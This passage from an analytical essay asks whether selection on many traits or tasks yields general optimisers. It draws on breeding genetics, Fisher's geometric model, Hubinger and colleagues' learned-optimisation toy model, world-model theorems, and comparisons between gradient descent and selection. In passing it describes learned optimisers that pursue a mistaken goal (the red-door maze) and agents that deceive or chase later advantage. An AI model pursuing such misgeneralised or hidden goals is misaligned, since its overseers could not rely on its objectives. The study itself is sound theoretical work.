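For n equally important traits, the index is therefore √n times as efficient as tandem selection, or 41% more efficient with two traits and 73% more efficient with three.

The advantage shrinks quickly when one trait dominates. If one of two traits has three times the λ of the other, the index is only 5% better than selecting on the more important trait alone. The best culling rule then almost ignores the lesser trait. A long list of criteria is therefore poor evidence of general pressure, since a filter may score twenty traits and still select almost entirely on one.

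The comparison also depends on the correlation between the measured traits. Young showed that for two traits with equal economic values, variances and heritabilities, the index is √(2/(1 + ρ)) times as efficient as selection on one trait, where ρ is the correlation between their measured values. If ρ is 0.5, the index is only 15% more efficient, because selecting on one trait already tends to pick animals that are good on the other. If ρ is −0.5, the index is twice as efficient.

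The breeder has to supply an index's economic values, which determine what counts as merit. Lin lists this among the limitations of index selection, along with sampling errors in the estimated variances and correlations, and the changes that selection itself causes in them. Two breeders who measure the same traits in the same field may select equally severely and still push their crops in different directions because they weight the traits differently.

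### Traits that move together

So far the breeder's equation, R = h²S, has described one trait at a time. For several traits, biologists use a version associated with Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold, who showed in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (1983) how to separate selection on one trait from selection on others that vary with it. The equation is

Δz = Gβ.

Δz lists the change in each trait's mean from one generation to the next. β lists the selection gradient for each trait with the other measured traits held constant, so the gradient is zero for a trait that has no effect of its own on which candidates survive. G is a table of genetic variances and covariances. Its diagonal entries give the heritable variance in each trait, and the others measure how much the genetic values of two traits vary together.

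For two traits, the equation becomes

Δz<sub>1</sub> = G<sub>11</sub>β<sub>1</sub> + G<sub>12</sub>β<sub>2</sub>,

Δz<sub>2</sub> = G<sub>12</sub>β<sub>1</sub> + G<sub>22</sub>β<sub>2</sub>.

A trait with no gradient of its own will still change if G<sub>12</sub> is not zero and selection acts on the other trait.

Suppose a maize breeder keeps the top tenth of the ears, selecting either for protein alone or for the sum of protein and oil. Each trait is measured in its own standard deviations and has a heritability of 0.5, and the non-genetic influences on the two traits are unrelated. The result depends heavily on the genetic correlation between protein and oil.

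| Genetic correlation | Select on protein: change in protein | Select on protein: change in oil | Select on the sum: change in each trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.88 | +0.44 | +0.83 |
| 0 | +0.88 | 0 | +0.62 |
| −0.9 | +0.88 | −0.79 | +0.08 |

With a genetic correlation of 0.5, a breeder who selects only for protein still raises oil by half as much. Narrow selection can therefore have broad effects. If the breeder selects for both traits, protein improves almost as much as it would if the breeder had selected for protein alone. This is Haldane's exception, in which the same genes affect both traits.

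When protein and oil have a correlation of −0.9, either trait responds normally if the breeder selects on it alone, but the breeder can hardly raise both. The field has plenty of heritable variation in each trait, but almost none in the combination of high protein and high oil. At a correlation of −1 there would be none, and even the most severe filter couldn't increase both traits. Broad selection needs heritable variation in the combination it favours, and examining one trait at a time doesn't show whether that variation exists.

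The Grants' finches show the same distinction. After a severe drought in 1977, the Grants estimated a selection gradient of 0.43 for bill depth, 0.23 for weight and −0.17 for bill length. Among birds of the same weight and bill depth, those with shorter bills did better. But if large birds with deep bills also tend to have long ones, the survivors' bills could still have been longer than average.

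A trait can have a positive selection differential whether the filter tests it or only a correlated trait, so anyone counting the traits a filter tests should use the gradients. "General pressure" could mean many non-zero gradients or many non-zero differentials, and a filter can easily produce many non-zero differentials with only a few non-zero gradients.

Gradients can separate only the traits that someone measured. If a researcher leaves out body weight, part of its effect will appear as selection on bill depth.

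### Fisher's geometric model

A breeder with a field of varied plants can select in almost any direction straight away. A population that depends on new mutations has to wait for a helpful one, which may take much longer if each mutation affects many traits.

The standard model of selection along many axes is Fisher's geometric model, which *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* describes in modern terms. An organism is a point in a space of n dimensions, one for each of n independent traits. The environment determines a single best point, and fitness falls with distance from it. A mutation moves the organism a certain distance in a random direction, so it can change every trait at once. Biologists call a mutation's effects on multiple traits pleiotropy.

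Let r be the size of the mutation and d the organism's distance from the best point. When n is large, the chance that the mutation brings the organism closer is about the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve exceeds

r√n / (2d).

Suppose a mutation is a fifth as large as the organism's distance from the best point. About 38% of such mutations are improvements when there are ten traits, 16% when there are 100, and less than 0.1% when there are 1,000. The organism needs to move in one particular direction, and in a space of many dimensions nearly all random steps are almost perpendicular to it. A step that moves the organism slightly in the right direction therefore loses more than it gains, because it also moves it sideways.

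Orr (2000), in *Adaptation and the Cost of Complexity*, calculated how the number of traits affects the speed of adaptation. With more traits, a mutation is less likely to spread through the population, and it raises fitness less if it does. Each effect multiplies the speed by about 1/√n, where n is the number of independent traits, so adaptation slows at least in proportion to 1/n. A species with ten times as many independent traits would adapt at most a tenth as fast. Orr called this the cost of complexity, and pointed out that it is considerably larger than Fisher's analysis had suggested.

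When a maize breeder selects on the sum of more traits, each trait gets a smaller share of the selection pressure, but the crop as a whole moves just as far. In Fisher's model, having more traits slows the whole movement, because the population must rely on random steps.

Biologists have questioned several assumptions behind the cost:

- Most of the dispute concerns universal pleiotropy, the assumption that any mutation can affect any trait. If mutations affect only small groups of related traits, an improvement in one group need not spoil the others. *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits* (2025) notes that recent studies favour this modular picture. A genome-wide study quoted in *The adaptive space of complexity*, a blog post, also found that most genes affect few traits, and that genes affecting more traits have larger effects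 on each. It concluded that pleiotropy had promoted the evolution of complexity.
- Modularity doesn't necessarily remove the cost. Welch and Waxman (2003), in *Modularity and the Cost of Complexity*, modified Fisher's model in several ways, including limiting each mutation to some of the traits. The changes reduced the cost only to a limited extent. Welch and Waxman also noted that there was little evidence on whether such a cost applies in nature.
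- The best point may move. *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* found that more complex organisms then take larger steps, whereas Orr had found smaller steps towards a fixed optimum. A complex organism waits longer for a helpful mutation, and can fall further behind in the meantime, which leaves room for a larger step. This result concerns the size of each step, so it doesn't imply that complex organisms adapt faster.

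Biologists still disagree about the extent of pleiotropy, in which one mutation affects several traits. *Extent and context dependence of pleiotropy revealed by high-throughput single-cell phenotyping* (2020) explains that many biologists expect pleiotropy to hold evolution back, because the more traits a mutation affects, the more likely it is to damage at least one. But the paper also describes an "omnigenic" view, based on whole-genome studies, in which many genes contribute indirectly to variation in many traits.

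The evidence gives a reason to ask how new candidates arise, because a process that can change one ability without changing the rest will respond to broad selection much better than one that alters everything at random. The evidence doesn't support a general law that selection on n traits is n times slower than selection on one.

### Which axes?

The phrase "many axes" doesn't specify which axes count. This is a bigger problem than the Arbital reader thought, because the number of axes depends partly on how someone chooses to describe the candidates.

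Take the breeder who selects ears on the sum of protein and oil. If we describe the ears by protein and oil, selection acts along two axes. Another breeder could plant the same ears and get the same crop, but describe the ears by their "richness", the sum of the two standardised scores, and their "balance", the difference between them. Selection then acts along one axis, because it favours richness and exerts no pressure on balance.

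This is true however many traits are in the sum. A filter moves the mean of the candidates from one point to another, which is a move in a single direction. With ten traits, the mean always stays the same in nine other independent directions, such as "more protein and less oil". Pressure along all axes is therefore possible only if "all" means a list of traits fixed in advance, not every direction.

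Biologists have the same problem when they count the dimensions of an organism. Counting genes can miss large differences between organisms. *The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks* (2011) points out that *Volvox carteri*, a multicellular alga, has the same number of genes as its single-celled relative *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*. Counting traits is also difficult because, according to *Natural variation at FLM splicing has pleiotropic effects modulating ecological strategies*, the number of traits a gene affects depends strongly on which traits researchers measure and on whether they look at cells, whole plants or populations. *Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects* (2026) found that measures of complexity for individual genes matched the predictions of Fisher's model more closely than comparisons between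 whole species had.

Orr suggested defining an effective number of dimensions for a species. If mutation and selection tie traits together, a population can behave as though it had far fewer independent traits than anyone would list. One common way to calculate an effective number is to rotate the axes until the traits no longer correlate, measure the variance v along each new axis, and compute

(Σv)² / Σv².

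For ten uncorrelated traits with equal variance, this gives ten. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, it gives about three.

The formula accounts for correlation between traits, but the researcher still has to decide which differences between candidates matter and how much. If a breeder lists protein and oil, which are uncorrelated, the effective number of traits is two. If the breeder lists five equivalent measures of protein alongside oil, the number falls to 1.4, although the maize hasn't changed. Changing the units of one trait can have a similar effect.

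"General" can also refer to whether a filter lets strengths make up for weaknesses or requires every candidate to pass every test. In the example with ten traits, the sum and the ten separate standards each raise all the traits equally on average, though the sum raises them further. However, about four in five of the ears selected by the sum are below average on at least one trait, while none selected by the separate standards are. If general pressure is expected to produce agents without weak points, the filter needs to require a minimum on every listed ability, which gives up some average strength.

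A definition can still use axes if the writer names them. "General" can mean that a filter produces a substantial selection differential on each trait in a stated list, and the conclusion the writer wants to draw should determine the list. To conclude that an agent will both plan well and deceive people well, the writer must list planning and deception and show that the filter selected for both, either by testing them or by testing something that varied with them. If the filter did neither, strong selection on a hundred other abilities would not support the conclusion.

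## Does selection on many tasks produce a general optimiser?

Performance on a task can count as a trait, so a filter that tests candidates on a thousand tasks selects for a thousand traits. A candidate could pass all the tests with a thousand separate routines, or with a single ability to work out what each task requires. The routines would probably not help with a new task, so this kind of selection might not produce a general optimiser, although the Arbital reader saw no obvious difference between general pressure of this kind and pressure towards being a general optimiser.

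### What makes an optimiser general

In a 2008 post, Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning optimisation that uses few resources and works on many kinds of problem. He contrasted humans with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue was extremely good at reaching winning chess positions but could do nothing else. Humans can play chess, build dams and design computers, although evolution never selected anyone for designing computers.

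Yudkowsky's definition concerns results, but Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimiser by its internal process. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a system is an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented within the system.

Deep Blue searched through possible moves, so it was an optimiser in this sense, but not a general one. A system with a stored response for every situation could do well in many domains without any internal search. Anyone who claims that general pressure produces general optimisers therefore has to show both that selection on many tasks produces internal search and that this search works on tasks the filter never used.

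### A toy model of learned optimisers

Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to explain why selection on many tasks might produce a learned optimiser. The outer process, such as natural selection or the training of a neural network, can apply P bits of optimisation power. The environment contains N kinds of task, and each requires a completely different policy, or rule for choosing actions.

Some of the P bits can go into tuning a separate policy for each task. Tuning for one task is no help with another, so each task gets only 1/N of these bits. The rest can go into building a learned optimiser, which applies x bits of its own to whichever task it faces. Building it costs f(x) bits, which leaves P − f(x) for tuning. The total optimisation applied to each task is then

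(P − f(x))/N + x.

Hubinger and colleagues assume that the outer process settles on the x that maximises this total, provided that f(x) is at most P.

Raising x by one bit uses about f′(x) bits of the budget, where f′ is the slope of f. Each task loses f′(x)/N bits of tuning and gains one bit from the learned optimiser, so raising x helps until f′(x) = N. Hubinger and colleagues do not specify f, but a simple choice is f(x) = x², for which each further bit uses more of the budget than the last. Then 2x = N, so the best x is N/2, unless the budget runs out first at x = √P. The table shows the results for a budget of 100 bits.

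| Kinds of task (N) | Power of the learned optimiser (x) | Bits spent building it | Bits of tuning per task | Total bits per task | Total with tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 99.75 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 24 | 26 | 25 |
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

With one kind of task, nearly all the optimisation comes from tuning. With 20 or more, the whole budget goes into the learned optimiser, and adding more kinds no longer reduces the total. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with plants and animals. Evolution has to spread its tuning over a vast range of situations, so plants' fixed responses have to be simple. Animals with nervous systems can use information from their surroundings to work out more complex behaviour on the spot.

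The model also implies that stronger pressure can make the agent rely less on its own search, because a process with enough power can tune a policy for every task separately. This is awkward for the phrase "strong, general optimization pressures". Suppose there are 100 kinds of task and f(x) is still x². With a budget of 2,500 bits, the best x is 50, and building the learned optimiser uses the whole budget. With a budget of a million bits, the best x is still 50, but the remaining 997,500 bits give each task 9,975 bits of tuning, so fixed routines supply more than 99% of the optimisation. With this choice of f, the learned optimiser supplies more than half of the optimisation only if the number of tasks is more than about 1.15 times √P, which is about 1,155 tasks for a budget of a million bits.

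Choosing x² also implies that the first bits of learned optimisation use up almost none of the process's own bits, which is probably unrealistic. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a search algorithm may improve performance only once much of it is in place. If we add a fixed requirement of 25 bits, so that f(x) = 25 + x², a learned optimiser is worth building only when there are more than ten kinds of task. A process with fewer than 25 bits available could not build one, however many tasks there were.

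### Where the model's generality comes from

Hubinger and colleagues say that their model makes many questionable simplifying assumptions, and they discuss several:

- The number of tasks, N, depends on how finely someone divides up the environment. An environment might have the same broad features everywhere but random details, or it might have two broad categories with little variation inside each. It is unclear which of these has the larger N. Counting axes of selection raises the same problem.
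- Every kind of task needs a completely distinct policy. If tasks have something in common, tuning for one will help with others, and the advantage of a learned optimiser shrinks.
- The cost of building the learned optimiser does not depend on N. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by saying that optimisation is much the same algorithm wherever it is used, but they concede that the cost will not be completely independent of N.
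- There is a limit to x, because a learned system has only so much computing power when it runs.

The most important assumption here is that the resources needed for the learned optimiser stay fixed as N grows. Deep Blue's search relied on the rules of chess and a way to score chess positions, so it would have needed new rules and a new scoring method to plan a dam. If every new task requires additions like these, the resources needed rise with N. The model leaves out this increase, and so assumes that one optimiser can work equally well on all N tasks. It explains why selection would favour a general optimiser if one were available for a fixed amount of resources, but it does not show that such an optimiser is available.

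The model also doesn't show that the outer process would find the best x. Natural selection and most training methods make small local changes. Hubinger and colleagues note that such a process may never reach a good learned optimiser if all nearby designs perform badly.

Selection on one task can also produce an optimiser with wider abilities. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training a system on a single long maze. A program that lists every turn would be long, but one that finds a path through any maze may be fairly short, so training that favours short programs might produce a system that can solve all mazes. Training a system to predict human behaviour might have a similar effect. People often act as optimisers, and a system that can reason about optimisation could probably reuse the same machinery to do its own optimising. A penalty on running time would make an optimiser less likely,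 because it would favour responses prepared in advance.

### Selection theorems

*Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) proposed a research programme to connect selection with an agent's internal structure more rigorously, by proving theorems. A selection theorem describes what sort of agent a process such as natural selection, machine learning or competition for profit will favour across a broad class of environments. It might state what form the agent's goals or world model take, how its parts interact with each other and with the environment, or how those parts relate to the physical system that makes up the agent.

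Wentworth counts several older results as selection theorems. For example, coherence theorems show that, under their assumptions, a strategy for accepting and refusing bets is equivalent to maximising expected utility unless some alternative does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. Selection should remove the inferior strategies if the alternatives are available. But the theorems describe only behaviour, so they don't show that the surviving agent calculates utilities. Wentworth considers the existing theorems incomplete and suggests looking for new ones in biology. For instance, organisms that stay in one place don't usually evolve brains, and he asks whether this could become a general theorem about agents.

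One reviewer of the proposal compared it with a theorem about sorting. Any method that sorts n items by comparing pairs needs at least on the order of n log n comparisons in the worst case, whatever computer it runs on. The reviewer hoped selection theorems would likewise hold however people build AI systems, but thought the coherence theorems describe an ideal type that real agents may not fit.

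Another difference is that the sorting theorem applies to every method that sorts correctly by comparing pairs, and anyone can check whether a method does, whereas a selection theorem may describe only the best possible agents. Wentworth allows such a theorem to leave out selection entirely. Whether a particular filter will produce an agent that good is a separate question, and the answer depends on the available variation, the number of rounds and what small steps can reach.

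### Why general agents need to know their environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved one of the clearest results linking wide competence to internal structure. By a world model they mean an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, the chances that a given action in one state leads to another state. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

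- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its probabilities never change, the agent can see what state it is in, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other.
- A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.
- Somebody gives the agent a goal, and the agent follows a fixed rule for choosing actions. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

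Given these assumptions, the agent's choices are enough to reconstruct the environment. For a transition with true probability p, the procedure gives an estimate that differs from p by at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If the probability p is 0.3 and the agent performs perfectly on goals up to depth 101, the estimate of p is accurate to within 0.065. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate at that depth, the error is still at most 0.092. For a perfect agent on goals up to depth 10,001, the error is at most 0.0065.

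The proof uses bets. Suppose that pressing a lever opens a door 30% of the time. The agent first bets on whether the door will open at most r times or more than r times, then presses the lever ten times. When r is 2, "more than" has a 62% chance of winning. When r is 3, "at most" has a 65% chance. A perfect agent therefore switches from "more than" to "at most" when r reaches 3. An observer who sees the switch can infer that the lever works between about 26% and 35% of the time, and a longer series of presses would narrow the range.

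The agent doesn't need to succeed at every goal for this to work, because the proof uses only about n goals for each transition probability. Richens and colleagues also tested the idea in a small simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't cover any of them. But the average error of the reconstructed model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents became competent at deeper goals.

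A filter could test thousands of goals without selecting for a world model if each goal must be met immediately after the agent's first action. Richens and colleagues proved that when every goal is of this kind, even perfect performance reveals nothing useful about the individual probabilities. For example, an agent choosing between two levers only has to know which is more likely to open the door. A smaller set of goals with many steps might require a world model.

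### What the theorem leaves open about goals

In the theorem, somebody gives the agent a goal, and the agent pursues it competently. This competence is general ability in something like Yudkowsky's sense, at least within one environment, but the theorem doesn't imply that the agent has a goal of its own. It also doesn't cover what the agent would do if nobody gave it a goal.

The theorem doesn't imply internal search either. An agent could follow an enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and every history of events. It would meet the theorem's assumptions, and an observer could reconstruct the environment from its choices. But it would never search, so it would not be an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it for planning.

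A world model also doesn't guarantee competence beyond the tested goals. Someone could build an agent that handles only the bets in the proof. Its choices would contain enough information to plan for any other goal in the same environment, as Richens and colleagues point out, but the agent might be unable to use it.

### Extensions in 2026

Richens and colleagues assumed an agent that sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions, provided δ is below one half. At one half, an agent only has to do half as well as possible, so it could settle every bet by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. The paper also shows that simpler goals are enough, each offering a choice between two sequences.

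The result for agents that cannot see everything is weaker than it sounds because, as Cifuentes notes, it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals have no time limit, so an optimal agent can commit to one side of the bet and then move at random until it has made enough attempts. It only has to know which side is more likely to win, and it may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes thinks a penalty for delay might make the result false.

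*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) presents its theorems as selection theorems in Wentworth's sense. They require good performance only on average over a set of tests, and they show what an agent with limited information has to remember. Suppose two different histories lead to the same current observation, but an event has a 90% chance of happening after one and a 10% chance after the other. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases must bet the same way, so it wins half its bets on average, while an agent that remembers which history occurred can win 90%. If the tests include enough cases like this, an agent with a high average score must have a memory that distinguishes the histories.

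Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* for agents that move between environments without being told which one they are in. Suppose a robot must turn left at a junction in one building and right at an identical junction in another. If it does nearly as well as possible in both, its memory at the junction must usually differ between the two buildings. If turning left works in both, the robot doesn't need to remember which building it is in, even if the buildings differ in many other ways.

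These necessity results all depend on which tests are used. Nayebi states that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must make a distinction its goals never test. Different sets of tests select for different internal structure, so a result about one set does not carry over to a general ability that set doesn't test. This is a reason to name the axes when calling a pressure "general".

Even an agent with a single goal carries some information about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers policies that are optimal for one reward function and depend only on the current state. If all environments are equally likely beforehand, learning which policy is optimal gives exactly n log<sub>2</sub> m bits about the environment, where n here is the number of states and m the number of actions.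 For 20 states and 5 actions this is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment needs 1,900 separate probabilities.

This amount is the same for every reward function that distinguishes between at least two states, and for both simple and complicated policies. Even a policy of always taking the same action provides 46 bits, because it would be optimal in few environments. The information is available to an observer who already knows that the policy is optimal. It would therefore be misleading to treat the 46 bits as evidence that the agent contains anything like a map it can consult.

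### Fixed routines and predictions

The case against expecting selection to produce general optimisers starts with the fact that many selected things carry out fixed routines. *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* (2026), a blog post, distinguishes two ways something can become good at achieving an outcome. Predictions about how to achieve the outcome may guide its behaviour, or a process may have selected the behaviour because it achieved the outcome in the past. A hacker breaking into a secure system relies on prediction, while bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic through selection. No bacterium has to represent the problem or look for a solution, and the bacteria have no plan to revise if the doctor changes the drug.

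The post argues that people often mistake selection for prediction because they readily see intentions behind behaviour that works well. They then expect the behaviour to adapt to new circumstances in pursuit of the same outcome. They can also underestimate how much optimisation produced a behaviour, because the selection happened earlier and no calculation is visible. For example, a traditional, elaborate way of preparing food may have an important benefit that nobody who follows it can explain.

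The post's claim that selected things generalise poorly is too strong as a general rule. Predictive optimisers are an exception, since the post says they all originally came from selection. It adds that what we see is often a mixture of the two, as in humans. Natural selection gave humans drives that promoted reproduction in the past, along with the ability to plan for situations that none of their ancestors faced. People now use that ability to invent contraceptives. Their abilities have carried over to new circumstances, where their goals are no longer linked to reproduction as they once were.

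Hubinger and colleagues describe the same possibility in an artificial agent. Suppose training rewards the agent for reaching doors in mazes, and all the doors happen to be red. In a new maze with blue doors, the agent might navigate skilfully to red objects that aren't doors. Selection on more mazes with red doors would improve its navigation without correcting its goal. So optimisation pressure may produce a general optimiser without determining what it optimises for.

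A commenter on the post suggested that selection would produce predictive agents when the environment is so complicated and locally varied that building an agent to handle the details is the easiest solution. This is close to the toy model's prediction for large N. Another commenter suggested that prediction is often a kind of selection inside the agent, which compares hypotheses and keeps those that fit best. On that view, the useful distinction is whether selection happens before or after the agent meets the problem. The post and its commenters offer chosen examples, which show that both outcomes occur but not how often each does.

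### New tasks and familiar ones

Changing the tasks shows the difference between the two readings of "general". Suppose a filter selects systems for solving mazes. If it uses the same 100 mazes in every round, a system can pass by storing 100 routes. If it draws new mazes each round, stored routes are useless, and selection favours systems that can find a path. Both filters select for success on many mazes, but only the one with new mazes selects directly for solving unfamiliar ones.

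General pressure is therefore pressure towards a general optimiser only if three conditions hold. The selection process must keep testing systems on unfamiliar tasks from the whole range over which the optimiser is supposed to be general. Working out a response must score better than following ready-made rules, and the selection process must be able to reach a system that does this. Testing systems on new mazes meets the first condition for mazes, but gives no reason to expect that the winner could run a company.

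Selection on many tasks can produce a large collection of narrow skills instead of a general optimiser if the tasks keep recurring and the process is powerful enough to tune a routine for each. Selection on a narrow task can also produce a general ability, as when a preference for short programs leads training on one maze to produce a program that can solve any maze. "General" should therefore describe the tasks used for selection, and whether the selected systems are general optimisers should be a separate finding. One way to check is to give them tasks that differ from those used for selection and examine whether they search for a solution or follow rules that happen to work on the new tasks.

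## Does the definition fit training by gradient descent?

Alignment writers most often apply "optimisation pressure" to the training of neural networks. Developers train these networks by gradient descent, which does not filter a population. A neural network is a large formula whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in four steps.

1. Run the network on a batch of training examples and compute the loss, a number that is higher the worse the outputs are.
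2. For each weight, calculate how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient.
3. Move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, in proportion to its slope.
4. Repeat with a new batch.

If w stands for the weights, L for the loss and ∇L for its gradient, each update replaces w with

w − α∇L,

where α is the learning rate, a number the developer picks to set the size of the steps.

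Flint's program for the square root of two can work this way, with the guess x as its only weight and (x² − 2)² as its loss. The slope at the starting guess of 1 is −4, so with a learning rate of 0.05 the next guess is 1.2. The guesses after that are about 1.33, 1.39 and 1.41. The program calculates each new guess from the previous one, so it never has two guesses to choose between.

### Matching the parts

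The table compares gradient descent with three processes that do filter. "Evolutionary search" here means making mutated copies of a network and keeping the best ones.

| | Breeding maize | Evolutionary search | Best-of-n sampling | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Ears in a field | Mutated copies of a network | n answers from one model | One network |
| Filter | Keep the ears with the most protein | Keep the copies with the lowest loss | Keep the answer with the highest score | None: the slope sets the change in each weight |
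| Inheritance | Seed, with the genes reshuffled | Copied weights | None: the model stays the same | The old weights carry over, plus a small change |
| Round | One season | One cycle of mutation and filtering | A single round | One update |

Gradient descent has a good counterpart for a generation and a nearly perfect one for inheritance, but none for variation among candidates or for the share that survives. The number of bits can't be calculated without that share, nor the selection intensity without variation. With only one candidate, the selection differential is always zero. Read literally, the definition implies that picking the better of two answers from a large language model involves optimisation pressure, but training the model does not.

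Developers do filter networks when they train several and release the best. Reinforcement learning also has some variation, because the model produces different answers and a reward function scores them. But the developer uses the scores to adjust the weights of one model, and both low-scoring and high-scoring answers contribute to the adjustment.

### A filter that follows the gradient

The gap is narrower than it appears in the table, because one kind of filter moves a network in the same direction as gradient descent. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) studies a simple evolutionary search that uses a single network. In each round, the search adds a small random number with standard deviation σ to every weight. If the loss falls, it keeps the mutated network. If the loss rises by ΔL, it keeps the mutated network with probability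 e<sup>−βΔL</sup>, where β sets how strict the filter is, and otherwise goes back to the old one.

Whitelam and colleagues proved that when the mutations are very small, this procedure is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise added. The learning rate is

α = βσ²/2,

so it rises with both the strictness of the filter and the variance of the mutations. Averaged over many separate runs, the noise cancels and plain gradient descent remains. Simulations with shallow and deep networks showed the same correspondence when the mutations had a realistic size.

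If the filter never accepts a higher loss, the average step is σ/√(2π), or 0.40σ, however steep the slope is. The breeding figures give the same answer. Very small mutations are about equally likely to raise or lower the loss, and the better half of a bell curve averages 0.80 standard deviations above the mean. The search stays where it is when it rejects the other half, so the average over all mutations is half that, or 0.40.

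Lande's equation for selection on several traits, Δz = Gβ, has a similar form, although β there is the list of selection gradients. If all the traits vary equally and independently, G reduces to a single number, and the population's mean moves in the direction in which fitness increases fastest. The learning rate corresponds to the heritable variance. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) argues more broadly that one law covers both learning algorithms and natural selection.

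Selection still differs from gradient descent in that it can use up a population's variation, whereas a learning rate only falls if the developer lowers it. The correspondence also leaves out efficiency. In a network with a million weights, a random mutation has a total length of about 1,000σ, but the average progress downhill under the strict filter is 0.40σ, or one part in 2,500 of that length. A gradient step of the same length points straight downhill. Fisher's model describes this difficulty for organisms with many traits, and gradient descent avoids it by calculating the downhill direction.

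The search and gradient descent also differ in how many bits of selection they use. The search keeps one of two candidates each round, which is one bit, while gradient descent follows the same average path with none. Whitelam and colleagues note that evolutionary methods do not correspond to simple gradient descent when populations of networks exchange information or when the structure of the network mutates.

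Genetic algorithms and gradient descent can both be called hill-climbing, but that does not settle what the trained network will be like. In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between two invented characters, Doomimir groups the two methods together as ways of climbing towards something that appears to work. He expects either to produce a network that behaves strangely on unusual inputs. Simplicia replies that this is an empirical claim, and points to evidence that differently built systems can arrive at much the same solution.

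### The case for calling it selection

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines selection pressures as forces that shape how biological or artificial systems evolve, by influencing how they adapt to their environment's demands. These pressures determine which characteristics thrive and which disappear. The definition does not require a population, and Hammond and colleagues call gradient descent on a training objective the most salient selection pressure in building today's most powerful AI systems.

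The same chapter, however, compares gradient descent on one agent to the development of a single organism, and the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to the forces that decide which organisms survive. An embryo's growth isn't selection among embryos, so the two comparisons treat gradient descent differently. The definition is broad enough to include both, but readers can't tell from the term whether something was filtered.

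Hammond and colleagues also describe an experiment that does have a filter. Vallinder and Hughes had populations of language-model agents play a repeated game in which each agent chose whether to cooperate, and let later generations inherit successful strategies. Claude agents kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini agents were often below 60%. The populations responded differently to the same selection rule, as two fields of maize would if they differed in heritable variation.

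Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a more detailed case for the term in its behavioural selection model. The candidates are patterns of cognition inside one network, rather than whole networks. These patterns are computations that affect what the AI does. A pattern has a lot of influence if it substantially changes the probabilities of the AI's actions in many situations. Selection means that a pattern gains or loses influence because of the behaviour it causes.

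One of its examples is a robot that collects rubbish. Suppose a circuit in the robot's network makes grabbing more likely when rubbish is nearby. If grabbing then earns a reward, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever made the robot grab, including this circuit, so the circuit will have more influence next time. A circuit that made the robot ignore rubbish would lose influence. A network can contain many circuits that push its behaviour in different directions, which provides the variation that the table lacked.

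A simple calculation supports the comparison. Suppose the robot grabs with probability p and gets a reward of 1 for grabbing and 0 otherwise. If a single weight sets the logarithm of the odds of grabbing, the slope of the expected reward with respect to that weight is p(1 − p). This is the variance of the robot's behaviour, and it also appears in the formula for the spread of a gene, s·p(1 − p). If the robot never grabs, the slope is zero, so training cannot strengthen the habit, just as a breeder can't select among identical plants.

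The two processes still run at different speeds. A small update changes p by α[p(1 − p)]², because the slope affects both the change in the weight and the effect of that change on behaviour. Starting from 1% instead of 50%, a gene spreads about 25 times more slowly at first, but this kind of learning is about 640 times slower. Someone who applies the equations of population genetics to training could therefore expect a rare behaviour to become common much sooner than it will.

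The model also can't predict what the AI wants from selection alone. A robot might grab rubbish out of simple habit, to get reward, or because it expects good performance to bring it some later advantage. If all three lead to the same actions in training, they earn the same rewards. Which of them develops then depends on what was in the network at the start and how easily training can build each one. Gradient descent also adjusts weights, which patterns can share, so a pattern can grow stronger without having caused any rewarded behaviour, just as oil content can rise when a breeder selects for protein.

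### Turner's objection to suggestive names

In *Dreams of AI alignment*, Turner objects to what such names encourage people to infer. He quotes an old memo about programmers who called the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". The memo recommended calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Turner thinks several alignment terms would fail that test. "Outer optimizer", for instance, may suggest that more optimisation is always better, even when the trained network generalises worse.

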